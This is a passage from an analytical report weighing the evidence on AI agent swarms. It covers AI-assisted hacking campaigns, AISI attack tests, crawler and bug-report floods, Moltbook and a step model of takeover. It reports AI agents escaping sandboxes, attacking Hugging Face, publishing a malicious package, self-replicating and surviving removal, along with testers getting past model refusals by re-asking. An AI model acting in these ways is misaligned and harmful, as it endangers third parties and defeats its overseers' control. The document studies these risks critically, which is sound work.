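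Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities. In its September 2026 report, it also published traces for several hacker groups, which largely addresses the complaint for the newer cases.

### Two groups of agents in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) assesses what AI added to the speed, scale and depth of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest example of a swarm comes from GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents working at the same time, and saved records let the agents resume a campaign where they had left off.

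The operation was large for such a group. It targeted about 50 organisations, and 13 more agents collected documents from public websites on a schedule. The agents did work that normally takes specialist knowledge. They took apart the software of network security devices, guessed where it might be vulnerable, wrote attacks and revised them until they worked on a laboratory copy. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not know about) in one month.

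It is unclear how many of those were real. Anthropic says the operators validated several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, but gives no number for the devices. It says AI meaningfully accelerated the research, but does not estimate how long the group would have needed without it. The known break-ins were more ordinary. The group took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

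In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported a faster operation. A hacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot, a prompt and some instruction files to set up a group of agents there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. They fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the six hours included planning and building the campaign, and that its speed and scale were more typical of a larger group.

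Bulk theft at this speed does not require AI. Mirai broke into 64,500 devices in 20 hours by trying a list of passwords. The agents mainly made it possible to build a campaign quickly and repair it when something failed.

The two companies also had different evidence about the hackers. Anthropic could see what they asked Claude to do, while Google's findings, according to CyberInsider, draw partly on investigations at organisations that hackers had broken into. Together, the two accounts make the general pattern more credible than either would alone. However, Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so we can't judge from them how well a typical hacker does with agents.

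### A worm that spreads through WeChat calls

Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) is a demonstration that the security company ran on three of its own phones. An Android phone called an iPhone through WeChat and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was still ringing. The iPhone then did the same to another Android phone. The victim does not have to answer. The caller must be on the victim's friend list, but this offers little protection because a worm can call from a friend's hijacked account.

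According to Calif, its AI discovered the flaw, and the team and AI together took about two days to find it and write the first attack, then another week to build the worm. But the company's timeline shows 19 days between 23 July, when its engineers learned of the flaw, and 11 August, when they completed the polished worm. WeChat had banned their accounts for several of those days, so the shorter figures may count only working time. Calif says such a project used to take a larger team months. People still decided what to target and how to test safely. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Assisted WeChat Worm Put 1 Billion Accounts at Potential Risk* notes that Calif used both open-source and commercial models but did not name them, so it is unclear whether open-weight models would have been enough.

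Nothing in Calif's description suggests that the finished worm carried an AI model. Spreading it would therefore have cost almost nothing, and an AI company could not have stopped it by closing an account. It also moved between iPhones and Android phones because both ran the same app, so the variety of equipment that Vishal Misra relies on would not have done much to contain it.

The dependence on one app also helped the defenders, because WeChat's owner, Tencent, could fix the flaw on its own servers without users having to update anything. Tencent told AFP that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw, according to The Standard. But Calif reported the flaw on 24 July and could not confirm that the fix protected everyone until 28 August. Those five weeks were longer than Calif took to build a worm, though Tencent would presumably have acted faster if one had already been spreading.

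Calif's claim that hackers could have compromised more than a billion phones or accounts goes well beyond what a test with three phones showed. Hackers would have needed additional flaws to take full control of a phone, rather than its WeChat account.

### The UK's simulated network attack

Companies' reports are a poor way to compare models because they describe hackers who achieved something. AISI gives each model the same test, "The Last Ones", which is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

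Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance, so the average number of steps is a better way to compare the models. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model AISI had seen complete its other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

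*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, extended the comparison to a new open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Forkast reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. That puts it roughly level with Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. AISI had estimated from earlier models that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

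GPT-6 Astra came out too late for this comparison. OpenAI rates its hacking ability "Critical", which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but failed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent at avoiding detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51.

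Detection is also the main thing missing from AISI's test. The model starts with access to the network, which contains flaws that AISI's experts put there. No one defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Suppose a real defender had a 5 per cent chance of catching and removing the attacker at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps without being caught would be 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. A model that finishes 60 per cent of undefended attacks would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. The test is more informative about attacks on small organisations that hardly monitor their networks.

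### Who pays for the agents and who can stop them

These attacks are cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but was much less capable. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. For $46,000, a hacker could have GLM-5.2 attack 1,000 networks.

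Those prices are for models that the developers run themselves. A hacker who wants to escape the developers' monitoring must run an open-weight model on other machines. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so they would fit on three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. At $2.50 to $4 per chip per hour, the servers would cost about $43,000 to $69,000 a month to rent. That is a lot for a student but not for a successful ransom gang, and several agents could share the servers.

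Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said several hacking groups had already switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

A hacker can also use a commercial model at someone else's expense by stealing a customer's API key, because use of the model is billed to the key's owner. Anthropic describes hackers who stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Another hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and the activity was harder to spot because it appeared to come from the keys' owners.

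Some hackers steal computing power. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes a Google case in which an intruder set up AI services in a victim's cloud account and then looked for more graphics chips. It also reports that prices for stolen credentials more than doubled in 2026. If demand caused that rise, a lack of computing power still limits hackers.

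The "leash" Rob Lee described is therefore real but looser than he suggested. Providers can cancel a stolen key only after they or its owner notice the theft, and an attacker no longer needs agents once the agents have written ordinary malware that spreads on its own.

Persistence is harder, because defenders learn to recognise malware. GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. This is the closest any of these hackers came to the adaptable botnet in Amodei's warning, but the group had only a little over 20 known targets, mostly governments and defence organisations. Anthropic says such attackers can change their malware faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory".

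### Directed swarms and runaway swarms

Over the next year, swarms that people direct are more likely to do serious damage than swarms that run out of control, and they have already done more. Attacks that nobody told agents to carry out have so far caused little lasting harm, whereas hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used Claude to steal more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and get into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One of the hackers broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all the work. The supplier breach is good evidence for Rahul Madduluri's point about widely used suppliers.

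Directed agents also have advantages over runaway ones. A person can choose a valuable target, obtain new accounts when a provider closes the old ones, and recognise when an agent is wasting time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Human involvement does not necessarily limit the harm. Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious attacks.

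Criminals do have reasons for restraint. They usually want money or data, which they cannot get if the internet stops working, and they can be arrested, as several alleged botnet operators have been. These reasons might not apply to a runaway swarm. It might also run on a better model, since an AI company's test agents can use its strongest models with the filters off. By contrast, none of the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. A runaway swarm is less likely than criminals to cause a disaster soon, but could be more dangerous if it got loose.

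A worm could also spread with nobody in control, even though a person chose its goal. Calif worries that a laboratory accident, or someone who gets hold of an unfinished version, could release a worm like its own. It compares this to WannaCry, a worm that hit hospitals after hacking tools leaked.

The reported damage is still far below Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. In one of Anthropic's cases, a hacker wanted $1.5 to $2.5 million for stolen data. To cause losses on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage, a group would probably need access to a widely used supplier and a reason to disrupt its customers instead of robbing them.

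### What defenders gain from the same tools

Defenders can use agents to find flaws before hackers do, as Calif did with WeChat, and to investigate attacks faster. Anthropic, for example, used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 campaign. Calif argues that AI will favour defence if well-intentioned people pay attention, because they outnumber malicious ones.

That argument is too simple, because after a flaw is found, defenders still have to repair it on every affected machine, while a hacker needs only one way in. But defenders with access to the best closed models are several months ahead of hackers who depend on open-weight ones. Defenders also have a good idea of what to fix, because Anthropic found that the attacks of 2026 mostly used familiar methods, including stolen passwords, phishing and flaws that already had updates.

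Large organisations will find it easier to use that lead. Tencent could protect every WeChat user with a fix on its own servers. A small hospital with a vulnerable network device has to wait for the manufacturer's update and then find someone to install it. GTG-10007's agents were searching for flaws in such devices around the clock.

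## Automated crowds on public sites

Automated visitors can strain a public site through sheer numbers, without breaking into it. Denial-of-service botnets do this on purpose, but much of the strain is a side effect of programs that collect pages for AI companies and of people who submit AI-generated text.

### What crawlers cost Wikipedia

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages one after another, often by following links. Search engines have used crawlers for decades, and AI companies use them to gather training data. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that downloads of images, videos and other media from its sites were using 50 per cent more bandwidth than in January 2024. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes the rise to AI crawlers. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by Wikipedia's volunteers, quotes the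 foundation as saying 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic came from bots.

Bots made only about 35 per cent of the page views, so each bot page view caused very roughly 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Wikimedia explained why in slides for the IETF, a body that sets internet standards. It has two main data centres and five smaller ones that keep copies of pages closer to readers. Many people want the same pages, so the smaller centres can often serve them cheaply from those copies. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the main data centres have to supply.

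Wikimedia identified the bots by checking whether visitors ran JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive. While moving some of its systems, it noticed that only a fraction of the most resource-intensive traffic ran this code, as a normal browser would. This method misses bots that use a full browser, and it can mistake a person browsing without JavaScript for a bot. It also doesn't show why somebody wanted the pages, so the link to AI training is a plausible inference.

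Agents can add to the load, as some did by repeatedly requesting one Vanderbilt University news page. But a crawler, even one owned by an AI company, doesn't need a language model to choose its next page. An agent may need hundreds of rounds of inference to open 1,000 pages, so a company that only wants copies of the pages will usually do better with a crawler.

### What "more than half of web traffic" counts

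Imperva, a security company owned by the French group Thales, estimates in its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) that automated programs produced more than 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025, up from 51 per cent the year before.

A bot, in this sense, is any program that sends requests automatically. A search engine's crawler is a bot, and so is a ten-line script that guesses passwords. Bots can guess passwords without AI, as Mirai did. According to Positive Technologies' *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), a summary by another security company, 29 per cent of bot attacks belonged to a category that includes password guessing, data scraping and scanning for flaws.

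Some of the coverage blurred this. IET, a British engineering institution, reported that "AI-driven automation" now outpaced human activity. Both IET and Positive Technologies said "bad" bots made up 40 per cent of automated traffic, while Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* and TechRadar gave the same number as a share of all traffic. Since automated traffic is 53 per cent of the total, the first version would make bad bots only 21 per cent of all traffic.

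Thales now lists AI agents as a separate category beside good and bad bots, but the 53 per cent figure does not show how much traffic they produce. TechRadar reports that AI-driven bot attacks grew more than twelvefold in 2025, though they could have started from almost nothing. If they had been 0.1 per cent of the total, they would have reached about 1.2 per cent.

Traffic is also a poor measure of the number of bots. A script that checks a ticket price every second sends 86,400 requests a day, more than 4,000 people would send by opening 20 pages each. Shadow AI Watch puts the sample behind the report at 17.2 trillion blocked requests. A sample of that size removes nearly all random error but not bias. Thales sells protection against bots, and the companies that buy it probably attract more of them than the average website.

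### The flood of bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, and its developers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began to pay for reports of security flaws, with rewards from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), by the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 477 reports by October 2024, or about six a month. Of these, 73 described real vulnerabilities, which is about 15 per cent.

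Language models then made it very easy to write a plausible report. In 2025 the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5 per cent, according to Stenberg. If each report takes two hours to check, the project's volunteers and staff would spend about 13 hours to find one real flaw at the old rate and more than 40 at the new one. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January.

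Stenberg had tried gentler measures first. According to LWN, a Linux news site that covered one of his talks, he added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. He blamed people more than AI, because they could submit a report with almost no effort and hope for a reward.

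The worthless reports mostly stopped in March, after the project dropped the payments and returned to HackerOne, the service it had previously used to receive reports. The total number of reports kept rising, though. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report now used AI to some degree, but the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent, according to a summary of the same post. Ending the payments probably drove away people who would submit anything for money. Better models probably helped too, and Stenberg's figures can't separate the two effects.

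Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. If 15 per cent of reports are valid, 30 a month contain four or five real vulnerabilities, compared with about one a month before October 2024. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg put the number at eighteen in his weekly email of 12 June 2026.

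Good reports can take more work than bad ones, because maintainers have to fix each real flaw, find out when it first appeared and explain it publicly. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours. He wanted companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers but did not expect them to.

Curl's users benefit from this. AI tools that the project itself used led to 200 to 300 repairs in 8 to 10 months. The newly reported vulnerabilities have all been of low or medium severity, and curl last published a serious one in October 2023. Still, attackers can run the same tools, so leaving reports unread would be risky. Stenberg's experience is good evidence that defenders may find flaws faster than they can repair them, even in an unusually careful project. Developers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django reported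 the same trend in an informal poll he ran.

The reports accumulated because many people had the same tools and the same idea. There is no sign that a swarm was behind any of this. OpenAI's agents came closer to causing a flood themselves with their uploads to RubyGems.

### The warning in Science

A crowd can also mislead people about what others believe. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warned that AI agents could create such crowds on social media. The journal Science published the article in January 2026. Its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa and Gary Marcus, who doubts that agents could paralyse the internet. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

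1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
4. operates with minimal human oversight;
5. can work across several platforms.

This definition is much narrower than the usual meaning of a swarm. Ten thousand accounts that repeat one slogan on a fixed schedule would not meet the second and third conditions. The agents on the German wiki shared answers, but they were trying to finish a task, not to influence anyone.

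The central danger is a false consensus. Suppose an operator wants a town to believe its tap water is unsafe. Some agents join a parents' group, others an anglers' forum and others a page about local politics. They spend months chatting about ordinary things. Then a few in each group mention the water, each in its own style, while the others like the posts and add stories. A resident who belongs to two of the groups sees people with no apparent connection reach the same conclusion. She takes their agreement as evidence and repeats the claim to her neighbours, who may trust it more because they know she is a real person.

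Agreement is good evidence only if people have made up their minds separately. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people who each estimate something, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that all of them are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as reliable as that of ten independent people. If one operator decides what 1,000 accounts will claim, ρ is 1 and the accounts together are only as informative as a single opinion, though readers still see 1,000 accounts.

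### The evidence behind the warning

The best-measured campaign that Schroeder and colleagues cite is one that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016 with human operators. It had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its posts. They note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the campaign may not have failed completely. They use the case to illustrate the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow to revise a message that isn't working.

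AI could remove those limits, but the campaign may have had so little effect because posts from strangers rarely change a vote, however many there are. If so, using AI to write posts would not help an operator much.

The evidence that models can persuade people is stronger. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory work in which conversations with a model shifted deeply held beliefs. But the participants had agreed to talk to the model at length, so the results may not apply to someone who scrolls past a dozen posts. The article also mentions deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. These are evidence that campaigns already use AI, but not that they use swarms, since one person with the right software can make a deepfake.

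Another example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are mainly meant for crawlers to collect, so that future models will learn from them. That is a reasonable explanation, since few people visit the sites. But copying articles does not require agents that adapt or hold conversations.

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" and say that platforms' design and people's growing scepticism could reduce them. They don't say when they expect malicious swarms to appear, and mention the "next few years" only as an opportunity to prepare. They also don't estimate how many such swarms exist today, and the extent of present use is unknown.

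### What people thought they saw on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, very soon after the article appeared in Science. The public could watch a very large crowd of agents there, but people were not supposed to post. Most users were agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that prompts an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post.

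Within days, agents on Moltbook seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, planning to talk in private, issuing manifestos against humanity and founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* quotes Elon Musk describing the activity as "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress escapes human control. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, found it one of the most incredible things he had seen.

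Security researchers at Wiz soon found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone on the internet, *Hacking Moltbook* reports. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how many accounts a person could create. According to the Russian outlet Afisha Daily, Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, which would be about a third of the claimed total.

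Wiz also found that people could post as agents with a simple command, and the site could not tell the difference. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he could have edited any existing post. A screenshot of an alarming post was therefore almost worthless as evidence of what an agent had done. The number of owners alone is weaker evidence of who wrote the posts, because one person can set up 88 agents and leave them to run by themselves.

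In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify which accounts were posting without a person telling them to. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while posts prompted by a person will come at irregular times. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours also average four hours but score about 1.1.

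Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent fell into the autonomous group, 55 per cent fell into the human-influenced group, and the other 30 per cent were unclear. Li also traced six of the viral stories, including the religion and the manifestos, to the earliest posts about them. None of those posts came from an account with clearly regular timing. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

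These percentages are rough. Li had no accounts of known status to test the method against, and 82 per cent of authors had posted too little to classify. An agent might also post irregularly because its owner keeps turning off the computer, rather than because a person is influencing its posts. Li's main check was an outage after which every account had to log in again, but the paper describes it inconsistently. It gives the length as 44 hours, although the stated start and end are about 68 hours apart. One passage says the human-influenced accounts returned first, and another says the regular ones did.

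Li's general conclusion is still convincing, because Wiz reached a similar one from the database without using the timing. Karpathy also changed his mind and called the site "a dumpster fire".

### What remained of the claim

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. That is a very large group, though far smaller than the 2.8 million registrations Moltbook claimed by the time Meta bought it in March. A few posts got most of the attention, as they do on human sites. This is weak evidence that the agents formed a society, because ranking popular posts higher can produce the same pattern.

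The agents interacted little with one another. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated in about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) examined 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days and found that anger was the main emotion in only 63. Half of the posts that received comments got the first within about 34 seconds, but long exchanges were rare. The paper concluded that the site was closer to a "harmless slopocalypse" than to a threat, although agents had published passwords and access keys there.

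Brach and colleagues also tested the fear that swarms could damage future models by contaminating their training data. When they trained a model on the posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37 to 19 per cent. The same amount of text from Reddit lowered the score to 21 per cent, so the harm had little to do with agents having written the posts. The experiment did not cover deliberate falsehoods like those the Pravda network spreads, which might do more damage.

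Moltbook also provides a real-world case of coordinated accounts. Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the study (131,399 of 405,707). Nearly all of their comments with a usable date were from 5 February, and the accounts almost disappeared after that day. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. They usually reached a new post within about 12 minutes, compared with 2.4 hours for other accounts, and chose posts with few votes.

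The share may be too high, because Brach and colleagues collected 2.2 million comments over a period that ended two days later. The four accounts wrote about 6 per cent of that total, which is still a large share for four accounts. Li attributes them to a human operator who used scripts, so they probably do not meet the Science article's definition of a swarm. There is also no evidence that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

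### Whether "hard to detect" can count as evidence

Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to vary what they write to evade older detectors, which look for accounts that behave too much alike. The four accounts support this part of the article. Their comments were more varied than those from ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated text would have missed them, but their timing revealed them. A more careful operator could have added random delays, but a swarm would have to avoid every such clue for months to stay undetected.

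Perhaps better swarms are already at work and nobody has noticed. The difficulty of detecting them would explain why nobody has found any, but it is not evidence that they exist. Let p be the probability that a swarm is active on a site before anyone looks, and d the chance that a search would find it if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

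Suppose p, the probability that a swarm is present, is 20 per cent. If a search has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a swarm that is there, finding nothing lowers p to 11 per cent. If the chance is only 5 per cent, finding nothing lowers p to 19 per cent. A failed search with weak tools is therefore hardly reassuring, but it can never make a swarm more likely, so anyone who thinks swarms are common needs another reason.

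Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be "the only reliable window" into how swarms behave. Simulations can help test detectors, but they can't establish that a swarm is active on a real site. Better evidence could come from the companies that run the models. Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 hackers because it could see what they asked Claude to do, and a provider might catch an influence campaign the same way. An operator running an open-weight model on rented servers would leave no such record. Platforms have data on logins and payments that outsiders lack, which is a good reason for the public audits and researcher access that Schroeder and colleagues recommend.

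For now, the measured harms from automated crowds are mostly lost money and time. Wikimedia pays for the crawlers' requests, and Stenberg spends his evenings on bug reports. Simple programs and individual people cause most of this harm, so it would continue even if no swarm ever formed. Propaganda aimed at crawlers is probably happening too, though its effect on models is uncertain. Manipulation of public opinion by autonomous swarms is still a forecast. Showing that it is happening would require tracing a group of accounts to one operator, establishing that agents chose the messages, and measuring whether the messages changed readers' minds.

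## How to tell a credible warning from a speculative one

Warnings about swarms usually mix past events with predictions. A reader can separate the two by writing the warning out as a series of steps and judging how strong the evidence is for each.

### Seven steps and five grades of evidence

For a swarm of AI agents to take over the internet with nobody directing it, roughly the following would have to happen:

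1. The agents get out of the place where their developer runs them.
2. They pursue a goal that harms other people.
3. They coordinate.
4. They obtain computing power that their developer does not control.
5. They spread to new machines faster than anyone removes them.
6. They survive deliberate attempts to stop them.
7. The damage reaches the size given in the warning.

Some routes skip a step. For example, a swarm could keep running on its developer's servers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and control hijacked devices from there. It would need computing power elsewhere only once the developer noticed.

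The best evidence for a step is that it has happened outside any test. An accident in a company's test or training run is nearly as good, because nobody asked for the behaviour, though the safeguards were often off. A simplified experiment is weaker, since the researchers asked for the behaviour and removed some obstacles. An extrapolation extends a measured result to a situation nobody has tested. An assertion has no measurement behind it.

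The table uses these grades for the cases so far. "Person" means people did the step, and a dash means the case offers no real evidence for it.

| Case | Gets out | Harmful goal | Coordinates | Obtains computing | Outgrows removal | Survives countermeasures | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary botnets | Person | Person | World | World, but no AI model | World | World | Millions of dollars for some victims |
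| Attack on Hugging Face | Accident | Accident | Accident | – | – | Failed | Private data copied |
| German wiki and RubyGems | Accident | Accident | Accident, on the wiki | – | – | Accident, against one volunteer | Four days without new accounts |
| Tests that reached real organisations | Accident | Accident | Accident, slight | – | – | – | Malicious package on 15 systems |
| Models that copy themselves | – | Person | – | Experiment | Experiment, with nobody removing copies | Extrapolation | None |
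| Hackers who direct agents | Person | Person | World | World | Experiment, on three phones | World, in part | Over a terabyte stolen from one company |
| Automated crowds | Person | Person | World, by script | – | – | – | Lost time and bandwidth |

The accidents are all evidence about how agents behave. They show agents escaping, attacking outsiders and working together. The evidence that anything can spread and survive comes mostly from ordinary malware and from people. No case shows undirected agents obtaining their own computing power and keeping it while somebody tries to take it away.

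A single grade can also cover quite different events. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude did not need an unknown flaw to reach the internet, because the test environment was already connected. Both this case and OpenAI's count as accidents, but only OpenAI's, in which the agents broke out of their sandbox, is evidence that agents can defeat one.

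A warning that combines the best result for each step into a complete chain has to show that the same system could do every step, or that one system could hand over to another. Live in the Future, a little-known website, puts agents "copying themselves across national borders" next to a rise in success rates from 6 to 81 per cent. But the copies that crossed borders were of Qwen, and the 81 per cent was Claude's success rate at installing somebody else's model.

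### What has changed since RepliBench

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could happen. RepliBench, AISI's set of replication tests, is based on a threat model that lists the steps, from obtaining resources to staying on new computers for a long time. AISI tested five leading models on 86 tasks and concluded that they were not yet a credible threat, although they could do many parts of replication and were improving quickly.

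Stating the steps makes it easy to see what later work added. Palisade's experiment and the Toronto worm combined several steps into one sequence, from breaking into a machine to running a new copy. Getting the weights out is still an obstacle for the best closed models, but not for open-weight ones. There has been almost no testing of whether an agent can stay on a machine while a competent defender is looking for it.

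RepliBench measures only capability. A model that passed every task might never try to replicate, and the tasks do not measure how fast copies would multiply or how much damage they would do. Anyone who cites a high score as evidence of a coming takeover needs separate evidence on all three points.

### Lessons from research on apes

The grades rank kinds of evidence, but an accident or experiment can still be badly reported. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argued that research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend) was repeating mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach apes language.

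For instance, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and the story became famous as evidence that she could combine words. Nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim's signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange.

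Summerfield and colleagues tell a similar story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't browse the web itself.

They ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs as well as the most striking example, to include control conditions, to state clearly which theory they are testing, and to be careful with words that imply beliefs or desires. A control condition is a comparison in which the suspected cause is missing. Without one, a study in which a model is told to misbehave, and does, may show only that models follow instructions.

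Some of the 2026 work does well by these standards. AISI, where Summerfield and his co-authors worked, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so readers can calculate a rate. Anthropic replayed the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, changing one thing at a time. Brach and colleagues compared training on Moltbook posts with training on Reddit text. Without that comparison, their result would have looked like evidence against swarms.

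The attack on Hugging Face is harder to judge, because it happened once and nobody can rerun all of it. But the records allow comparisons within the attack, which show, for example, that agents were far more likely to discuss unsolved tasks. One of the main complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp* also does not apply to this attack, because the agents were not acting out a contrived story that pushed them towards wrongdoing. They broke the limits of their task and attacked a real company, so "the model was following instructions" is a poor explanation.

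According to The Decoder, the questions METR wants investigators of such incidents to answer include which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. The answers would help researchers use a single incident as evidence about future ones.

Evidence about hackers' use of AI has the weakest controls. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) tries to measure "uplift", or how much more an attacker could do with AI than without it. That is the right comparison, but no matching group of hackers attempted the same break-ins without Claude.

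Care with words that imply mental states matters most when describing the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wrote that the agents acted essentially as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve "deception" for a system that gives out false information while keeping an accurate version to itself. One could similarly reserve "devotion" for agents that give up something they could still have had, which these agents mostly did not. It fits the transcripts better to say that agents with little left to lose ran risky experiments for the others, though the servers were just as compromised under either description.

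Summerfield and colleagues also warn against reading a model's chain of thought literally. Anthropic later admitted making this mistake in its first account of its own incidents.

Researchers in a fast-moving field might object that a model will be obsolete by the time they have run every control. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, and that an early, rough report is sometimes justified. But they don't accept that a large possible harm justifies a lower standard of evidence. I think they are right to separate the strength of the evidence from the size of the possible harm, since a government can act on weak evidence without pretending that it is strong.

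### Multiplying the steps

Once the steps are written down, one can put a number on the whole chain:

P = p1 × p2 × … × p7

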